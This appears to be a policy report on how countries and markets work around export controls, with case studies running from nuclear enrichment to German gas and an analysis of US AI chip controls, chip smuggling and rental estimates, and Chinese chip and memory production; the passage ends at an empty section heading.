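The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that export controls could not completely block the spread of weapons but could buy time, and that their benefits were hard to measure. We can learn more from a few sources that start from a defined population or follow one market from before a cutoff until after it.

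### A list of nuclear plants

In *Almost nuclear* (2015), Fuhrmann and Tkach tried to list every plant built between 1939 and 2012 that could enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel. They searched for evidence of such plants in the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, since a country without one was very unlikely to build one. They found plants in 31 of the 69, or 45 percent. Ten of the 31 went on to build nuclear weapons. The original list had 241 plants, and a later version, described in Wolfram Research's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), has 253.

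The 45 percent is not a success rate, because many of the other 38 countries presumably never tried. Fuhrmann and Tkach also set a low bar by counting any plant on which construction had started, although most were eventually finished. They included laboratory-size plants too, which made up about 40 percent of the total.

Of the 31 countries, 27 had foreign help with at least one plant, but only 70 of the 241 plants had it. The figures differ so much partly because a few countries, above all the United States and Russia, built a large share of the plants. The share of countries is probably the better guide to what a newcomer can do alone, and it makes Kemp's view that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge unaided look somewhat optimistic. It doesn't refute him, because countries may accept help they could have done without, and the list includes reprocessing, which he did not study.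 The data count only transfers approved by a foreign government as help, so a plant equipped by a company that broke its own country's export law can appear as unassisted.

At least six countries built plants that used more than one enrichment method. The United States ran diffusion and electromagnetic plants at Oak Ridge, and the Soviet Union converted a Siberian diffusion plant to centrifuges in the early 1970s. Australia and Brazil each had both centrifuge and laser facilities. The WISE Uranium Project's list of the world's enrichment plants includes both diffusion and centrifuge plants for China and France. Few of these cases look like substitution forced by a control. France, for example, closed its diffusion plant at Tricastin in 2012 and has a centrifuge plant at the same site, which is ordinary modernization. Iraq is the exception, because it chose a second method partly to avoid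 controls.

### Could rivals buy it elsewhere?

Since 1977, US law has barred the government from controlling goods that a rival can freely get from other countries, unless the president decides that national security requires it. A product meets this foreign availability test only if the foreign version is not itself under US controls and the supply is large enough for the rival's military needs.

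*Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that by July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments of foreign supply and finished nine. Two led to decontrol, one for automatic wafer saws and one for a type of infrared detector. In three others, officials reinterpreted the rules and decided that the product needed no license. They found no adequate foreign supply in the remaining four, which included the step-and-repeat mask aligner, a machine used in chipmaking.

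The true rate is probably higher than two in nine. Commerce had drafted findings in ten more cases, concluding in all ten that the item was available abroad. Commerce officials told GAO that the Defense Department often disputed such findings but had never opposed a finding that an item was unavailable abroad. If the drafts count, Commerce's analysts found foreign availability in 12 of the 16 cases where they reached a view either way. The rate therefore ranges from 22 to 75 percent, depending on whether one counts final decisions or analysts' opinions.

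Neither figure applies to controlled goods in general. Companies and industry advisory committees prompted 17 of the 35 assessments, presumably because they already suspected that foreign firms were selling the item. The test also counts only whether someone else sells the same thing, so it leaves out cases where a target could reach the same capability by a different method.

The time these decisions took is easier to interpret. Commerce was supposed to decide within 90 days, but its nine completed cases took 16 months on average, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. For the wafer saws, getting the allies to agree to lift the control on sales to the Soviet bloc then took another eight months. A control could stay in force for two years after the government had reason to think it was pointless. The procedure still exists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's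 *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, but the count is almost forty years old.

### How fast an illegal market recovered

Governments also restrict precursors, the chemicals producers use to make illegal drugs. Because officials record drug prices and purity, economists can follow a market's recovery almost month by month.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, but they found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

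The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity and hospital admissions came close to their earlier levels within about 18 months. Judged by price alone, the control would have looked like a failure while it was still keeping people out of hospital. Still, the benefit lasted a year and a half at most, and the figures show only that supply recovered, not whether producers found a substitute, a new supplier or a way around the rule.

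Geography may matter. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the episode with a heroin shortage in Australia, whose isolation let police cut off much more of the supply than American authorities could.

Later American rules targeted over-the-counter medicines that can serve as methamphetamine precursors. States adopted the rules at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. They estimate that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent. The rules had a lasting effect on where people make the drug, but users can still buy methamphetamine made in another state or country.

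More recent recovery times are hard to find. Midgette and Reuter (Brookings, 2024) say synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based ones, partly because producers can choose among many precursors. They also urge the government to restore researchers' access to the federal database of drug prices and purity.

Four months is probably near the fast end of what a restricted party can manage. Drug producers are numerous, already break the law, and can each try something different. They only have to make the same product as before, whereas a country denied advanced chips has to keep up with a product that improves every year.

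### Germany's gas: the forecasts and the result

Russia's 2022 gas cutoff is unusual because economists published their forecasts beforehand. In March 2022, Moll and several co-authors predicted that losing Russian gas would cost Germany 1 to 3 percent of output in the first year. Studies paid for by business associations and trade unions predicted 6 to 12 percent. The mild downturn that followed was much closer to the lower forecast. Nobody can observe how the economy would have done with Russian gas, but the 12 percent forecast could be right only if the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent.

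The low forecast rested partly on a formula that needs only three numbers:

Change in national spending ≈ (s + ½·Δs) · ln(m/m0)

Here s is the share of national spending that goes on imported gas, Δs is the rise in that share after the cutoff, and m/m0 is the fraction of imports that remains. If substitution is hard, buyers bid the price up and Δs is large, so the formula accounts for bottlenecks without modelling each factory. The economists took s as 1.2 percent, assumed it would quadruple to 4.8 percent, and considered a 30 percent fall in imports. The bracketed term is then 3 percent, ln(0.7) is about −0.36, and the loss is roughly 1 percent. For the loss to reach even 4 percent, gas would have had to rise to about a fifth of all national spending. The share actually rose from around 1 percent to around 4, close to their assumption.

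Their August 2022 forecasts of gas savings were close for industry and households but far too high for power stations. They expected industry to cut its use by 26 percent, households by 16 percent and power stations by 45 percent. The actual cuts by the following March were 26, 17 and 2 percent. Power stations could not save much because French nuclear plants produced less than usual and a drought had reduced hydropower.

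Germany also adjusted less by saving gas than by importing more from other countries. The lost Russian gas was 41 percent of the country's normal consumption over those nine months, and extra imports from elsewhere equaled 33 percent, nearly half of them from Norway. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper, thought the biggest reason for the mild outcome was that Germany did not have to adjust alone. A country whose suppliers coordinated their refusals to sell would not have the option of importing more from elsewhere.

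Industry had expected damage to spread from one sector to the next. In March 2022, the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. When gas became expensive, BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site and got it from its plants abroad and from other producers instead. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues suspect that executives judged the whole economy by single production processes. Many of these processes cannot run without gas, but an economy can still replace what they produce. Lobbying may also explain some of the warnings.

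Hamilton's more serious objection was that the simple version of the model assumes all workers and machines stay in use, which nearly rules out a recession from the start. After past oil shocks, people stopped buying large cars, and the workers who made them lost their jobs. He agreed that this effect was small in Germany. Tarek Hassan, the other commentator, added that such forecasts hold only if prices are free to rise. Germany paid households and firms a lump sum based on their past consumption, so anyone who used less gas still saved the full market price. Output figures also leave out some of the harm, since German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950.

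### The cases side by side

The table below covers 19 historical cases, roughly in order of speed. Times are measured from when the restricted party lost the input or knew that it would. "First success" means a working result, and "scale" means enough to cover most of the need. "Other suppliers" includes both legal purchases and evasion.

| Input and restricted party | Main response | Years to first success | Years to scale | Cost penalty | What stayed out of reach |
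|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption, foreign users, 1992 | Other suppliers | 0 | About 8 | Often none | Strong default settings for ordinary users |
| Ball bearings, Germany, 1943 | Substitution, rebuilding | Under 1 | Under 1 | Unknown | A few uses that needed ball bearings |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2010 | Other suppliers | Under 1 | Under 1 | Low | None reported |
| Drug precursors, US producers, 1995 | Unclear | About 0.3 (price) | About 1.5 (purity) | Price tripled, then fell back | None lasting |
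| Medical masks, US, 2020 | Replication | Under 1 | About 1 | Unknown | None reported |
| Russian gas, Germany, 2022 | Other suppliers, saving | Under 1 | Under 1 | Gas rose from 1% to 4% of national spending | Cheap gas for heavy users |
| Natural rubber, US, 1942 | Substitution | Under 1 | About 2 | 2.8 times the cost of a prewar stockpile | Airplane tires |
| CFC cleaning solvent, electronics makers, 1987 | Substitution | Under 1 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
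| Supercomputer, India, 1988 | Substitution | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Problems that do not split into parts |
| CFCs in spray cans, US makers, 1974 | Substitution | Under 4 | About 4 | None; it was cheaper | None reported |
| Centrifuges, Pakistan, mid-1970s | Evasion, replication | A few | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Rocket engine, India, 1993 | Replication | About 20 | Unknown | Unknown | Independence from Russian engines until 2014 |
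| Fighter engine, China, late 1990s | Replication | Over 25 | Just beginning | $22 billion on engines in 2010–2015 | Proven durability; airliner engines |
| Propeller milling machines, Soviet Union | Evasion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Microelectronics, Soviet Union | Evasion, replication | Unknown | Never caught up | Unknown | The current generation of chips |
| Enrichment, Iraq, 1981 | Substitution | None in 10 | Never | $1–10 billion in all | Highly enriched uranium |
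| Enrichment plant, Libya | Evasion | None | Never | Unknown | The plant |
| Halon for aircraft, airlines, 1994 | Recycled stock | None in 32 for cargo holds | Not yet | Unknown | Engines and cargo compartments |
| Heavy rare earths, carmakers, 2025 | Waiting for licenses | None in 2 months | Not yet | Costlier magnets | Most heat-resistant magnets |

The restricted party got at least a first working result in 15 of the 19 cases. Eleven of these took no more than about five years, two took twenty years or more, and the two Soviet cases are hard to date. In ten of the eleven faster cases, another seller, a known alternative or a working design already existed when the shortage began. The route in the eleventh, the drug market, is unclear. Both slow cases were engines that India and China had to learn to build themselves, to very demanding standards.

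A known alternative improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. Iraq chose a method that had worked in the 1940s and still failed. Opposition from other governments also seems to lower the odds. Of the eleven cases in which another government withheld the item through an export rule or an embargo, five brought a first success within about five years, compared with six of the other eight. The success rate would probably be even lower against governments that coordinate well, since Japan in 2010 and Germany in 2022 could both turn to other sellers.

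These numbers are so small that reclassifying one or two cases would change them noticeably. The cases are also not independent, because three concern uranium enrichment and another three concern ozone-depleting chemicals. All 19 are in the table because someone documented them, so the selection problem applies here too.

The gaps in the table also make substitution look faster than it is. Only eight cases have a usable figure for years to scale, and none is longer than about eight years. The blanks and failures include the engines, Soviet chips and aircraft halon, which took longest to reach scale or never did, so an average of the known figures would be far too short. Cost is worse documented. Rubber is the only case in which anyone has compared the full cost of the substitute with the cost of securing the original material in advance.

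## What do AI chip controls cover, and how much leaks through?

A Chinese company that trains a good model on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips has not found a substitute for them. Judging how replaceable the inputs to AI are therefore requires knowing which inputs the controls cover and how much restricted hardware Chinese companies use anyway.

### From machines to models

AI depends on a long supply chain. Factories use specialized machines to make processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Finished chips go into servers in data centers. An AI company can own a data center or rent computing power from one over the internet. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who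 has the file can run or copy the model.

The United States now restricts China's access to every link except the last, but it added the restrictions in stages.

| Link | Main restriction on China | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | US export licenses; similar Dutch and Japanese rules | October 2022 (US), 2023 (allies) |
| High-bandwidth memory | US export licenses | December 2024 |
| Finished AI chips | US export licenses above set performance levels | October 2022 |
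| Data centers in third countries | US licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | November 2026 |
| Rented computing | US licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | November 2026 |
| Trained models | None on weights; the US withdrew a planned control | – |

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims for the 2022 rules: to cut China off from the best chips, to keep it from making its own, and to keep it from building the machines to make them. CSIS expects controls on machines to hold better than controls on chips, because the machines are made in small numbers and are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and are easy to hide. Model weights are even easier to move, since copying them costs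 almost nothing, as with the encryption programs of the 1990s.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted versions but had slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, making it good at running already-trained models. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s. All these sales were legal, and the buyers didn't have to find substitutes because Nvidia had redesigned its chips to comply with the rules.

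In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could each have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027, and up to twice that if they adopted matching controls. The rule also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

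Policy on individual chips changed direction several times. The Commerce Department required licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. That December the government said it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications case by case. It also put a 25 percent tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The paper argues that the reversals made it hard for allied countries to plan. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan.

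Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). None of the three bills was law at that point.

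The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing restricted machines in China to a requirement for US permission. The servicing rule could still matter a good deal because, unlike a ban on new sales, it would cover machines China already has.

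The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Tracking would help against smuggling, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays where it is supposed to be.

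### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing has also limited the flow of American chips, restricting imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restriction on the chip. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Beijing has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips and was lukewarm about the H200. A Chinese company that uses domestic chips may therefore be following orders from Beijing rather than adapting to an American control.

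IFP, an American think tank, expects Beijing to use procurement rules to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. If so, American chip sales would add to China's total computing power without displacing Chinese production. IFP's view conflicts with Baums's argument that American controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Both could be partly right, since Beijing's policy may be a response to the controls. But if IFP is right about the present, lifting the controls would no longer do much to weaken China's chip industry.

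China has responded with its own export controls. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its blacklist. China broadened its rare earth controls that autumn, which Tan describes as a response to this extension and to American tariffs. The two governments then suspended the extension and the broader rare earth controls. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

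### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly diverted anything (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The amount smuggled is much harder to establish.

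Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which means dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it understates chips like the H20. Three estimates are available:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
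| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smuggled chips might have supplied 1 to 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains its method in the most detail. It estimates the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors or journalists have alleged, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowers that number for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and scales it up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for chips that never pass through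 such a seller. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI draws them at random many times from plausible ranges and records the spread of totals. The median was about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second, and Epoch AI combined the two sets of results.

The two methods agree fairly well, but their inputs are weak. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diverted chips have come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It based this guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range for sales per seller is even wider, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

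Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research organization. Megaspeed's data centers seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. The US Justice Department is investigating, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

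Courts have confirmed much less. A plea deal in one American case covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. A second federal case, from March 2026, involves $170 million, and CSIS reports that Singapore has charged three men over $390 million of servers. Epoch AI says most allegations in its database are unproven.

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its gray market on CNAS's work, so the three estimates do not independently confirm one another. Single events can also shift the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Super Micro case.

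Customs records provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference were spent on servers like those in the Super Micro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive, but its size makes totals near the bottom of the published ranges harder to believe.

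The controls still make things harder for buyers of smuggled chips, who can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price and get no service from Nvidia. The amount smuggled also seems to depend on which chips buyers can get legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the three months when the H20 was banned, and Epoch AI thinks demand for smuggled chips fell at first when the US government lifted the ban.

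### Renting the chips abroad

Chinese companies may use even more American computing power by renting it. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Those models therefore don't show what Chinese engineers can do without restricted chips.

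As Tan explains, none of this broke American law in May 2026. Export rules applied to moving a chip, so they did not cover using one remotely from another country. The Commerce Department could have attached conditions to the licenses for chips going to foreign data centers, but had not. It had even less authority over data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American company there is not an export.

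ChinaTalk estimated the total by adding up known and suspected projects, including large data centers that serve Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, and multiplying the result to allow for unknown ones. Its median is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts instead with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. It subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves 16 million, and then what American AI developers have reserved, which leaves about 9 million. It estimates that China uses about 670,000 of those.

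ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's account of Alibaba and ByteDance. Training mostly needs fast connections between the chips, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. The size of an individual contract can still limit training. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adjust an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

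The United States closed much of this route with a new rule on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, by the conversion that Rhodium Group used for the Diffusion Rule. INF Tech's arrangement would be more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about fifty times. Data centers must also identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

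Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would give the Commerce Department firmer authority by defining remote access as an export. It would also cover data centers in the United States.

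One argument for leaving rentals alone was that American intelligence agencies may be able to learn what Chinese developers are doing on American-run clouds. Another was that the rule might lead Southeast Asian data centers to switch to Chinese chips. Tan also warns that Washington can no longer threaten to cut off access once it has done so. However, the government can end a rental contract, while it has no practical way to recover a smuggled chip. The rule therefore tests how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips, unless they hide who they are.

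### What the leaks add up to

ChinaTalk's figures for all sources allow a rough comparison:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents (median) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 100% |

A colleague at ChinaTalk arrived at almost the same total by working backward from what China's AI models would need. Smuggling and renting together make up 52 percent of the total, or 55 percent with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling and 45 percent with the lower estimate for rentals. Leakage has roughly doubled Chinese companies' computing power, assuming they would not otherwise have bought or made more chips of other kinds.

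Even the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese companies include some leakage. CSIS reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 2 million chiplets for Huawei's AI processors before it discovered who the customer was. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two chiplets, so that would be enough for a million processors, and ChinaTalk counts only 650,000 produced so far. If all 650,000 contained TSMC's chiplets, leakage would account for about 70 percent of China's computing power. This is an upper limit, because nobody has published how many of them contained TSMC's chiplets.

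Under the controls, China is still far behind the United States in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's customs-based explorer of chip imports, released in October 2026, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. The United States might have led without any controls, so the present gap doesn't measure their effect.

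## Can advanced AI chips be made without the restricted machines and memory?

Chinese companies already make AI chips without the most advanced lithography machines, and they are starting to do without foreign memory. These chips are weaker than the foreign chips China cannot buy, and far fewer are made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Many of Huawei's earlier chips contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea, so its past output overstates what Chinese factories can do alone.

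### What an AI chip needs

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them supply the data.

Chipmakers use light to print the circuits of a logic die, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into the same area. ASML's EUV machines use a much shorter wavelength than the earlier deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML spent decades developing EUV and depends on specialized suppliers for parts such as the mirrors, so a competitor would have to match both ASML and its suppliers.

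HBM makers stack thin memory dies and connect them vertically, which is hard to do reliably. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These three companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants through 2030, so a newcomer has to catch up with competitors that are expanding fast.

Advanced packaging connects the logic and the memory through thousands of tiny wires on a shared base. The size of a single die is limited, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. One bad connection can ruin a package full of expensive parts. TSMC does this work for Nvidia. Packaging is less of a chokepoint for China than EUV or HBM, because foreign companies have outsourced chip assembly to Chinese firms for decades.

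Since a finished chip needs both logic and memory, whichever is scarcer limits output.

### Older machines and smaller dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes advanced chips without EUV machines by using DUV machines to print a single layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time, adds cost and creates another chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further this decade than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process, which TSMC reached in 2020.

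Yield is the share of dies that work. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, described SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometer-class processes as poor, partly because large dies are hard to make without a defect.

Larger dies are less likely to work because every extra patch of silicon must also be free of defects. Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone chips. If 70 percent of these small chips work, only about 12 percent of dies nearly six times as large will (0.7 to the power of 5.8 is about 0.12). The 70 percent is an assumption, but the pattern helps explain Huawei's latest design. Many of the dies in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei made each logic die about 40 percent smaller. At the same assumed defect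 rate, that would raise the share of working dies from about 18 percent to 35 percent.

Cost estimates are rougher. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic but the same memory speed. Selling prices are also a poor guide to production costs, especially in an industry with as much state support as China's.

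SMIC makes dies in quantity despite poor yields. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that hold many dies) a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. They thought a single-digit percentage of that capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies.

But SMIC still relies on foreign machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output of lithography machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Chinese toolmakers have done much better with the machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them.

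China also has an EUV prototype, but it had not made any chips by August 2026, according to James. In October a Shanghai start-up presented an EUV light source and said 90 percent of it was Chinese. It produces 15 watts, far less than commercial chipmaking needs. The light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. Epoch AI expects no Chinese alternative to ASML's advanced machines until after 2030.

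### The memory shortage

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded that HBM had become the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. China had bought about 13 million stacks from abroad, mostly from Samsung. About 7 million of these arrived in the month after the United States announced its memory controls in December 2024, before they took full effect. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. Chinese negotiators seemed to agree that HBM was the main constraint, since they asked Washington to relax the controls on it but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

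Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with plenty of memory. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000, but they were wrong to expect that Huawei could not make a million chips in total. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million.

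Part of the difference comes from foreign HBM that lasted longer than expected or was smuggled in. The rest comes from substitution. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, around slower memory that the Chinese company CXMT could probably supply in bulk. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei made it usable by designing the 950PR for a narrower job, processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer. Germany rationed its ball bearings in a similar way in 1943.

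Here is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production by source of memory. The last two columns apply its conversion rates to H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 44% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 | 38% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
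| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

The total is slightly less than the 880,000 that Epoch AI reports. Chips with some kind of Chinese memory would supply about 58 percent of Huawei's computing power, but those with Chinese HBM would supply only 14 percent. The newer chips are also rated at about 0.5 H100-equivalents each, compared with 0.76 for the older 910C. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI rates the newer chips and the 910C at different numerical precisions, but smaller dies are a likely reason for the drop.

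Even 14 percent may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. More of the 950DT's memory could therefore be foreign than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled HBM speculative.

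The foreign stockpile should be gone by the end of 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if smuggling supplied ten times as much memory as Chinese producers, Huawei's output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times as Chinese HBM production expands, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. The shortage of memory causes most of the gap today, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter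 almost as much. The lack of EUV machines is a major cause of that weakness.

### Joining many weak chips

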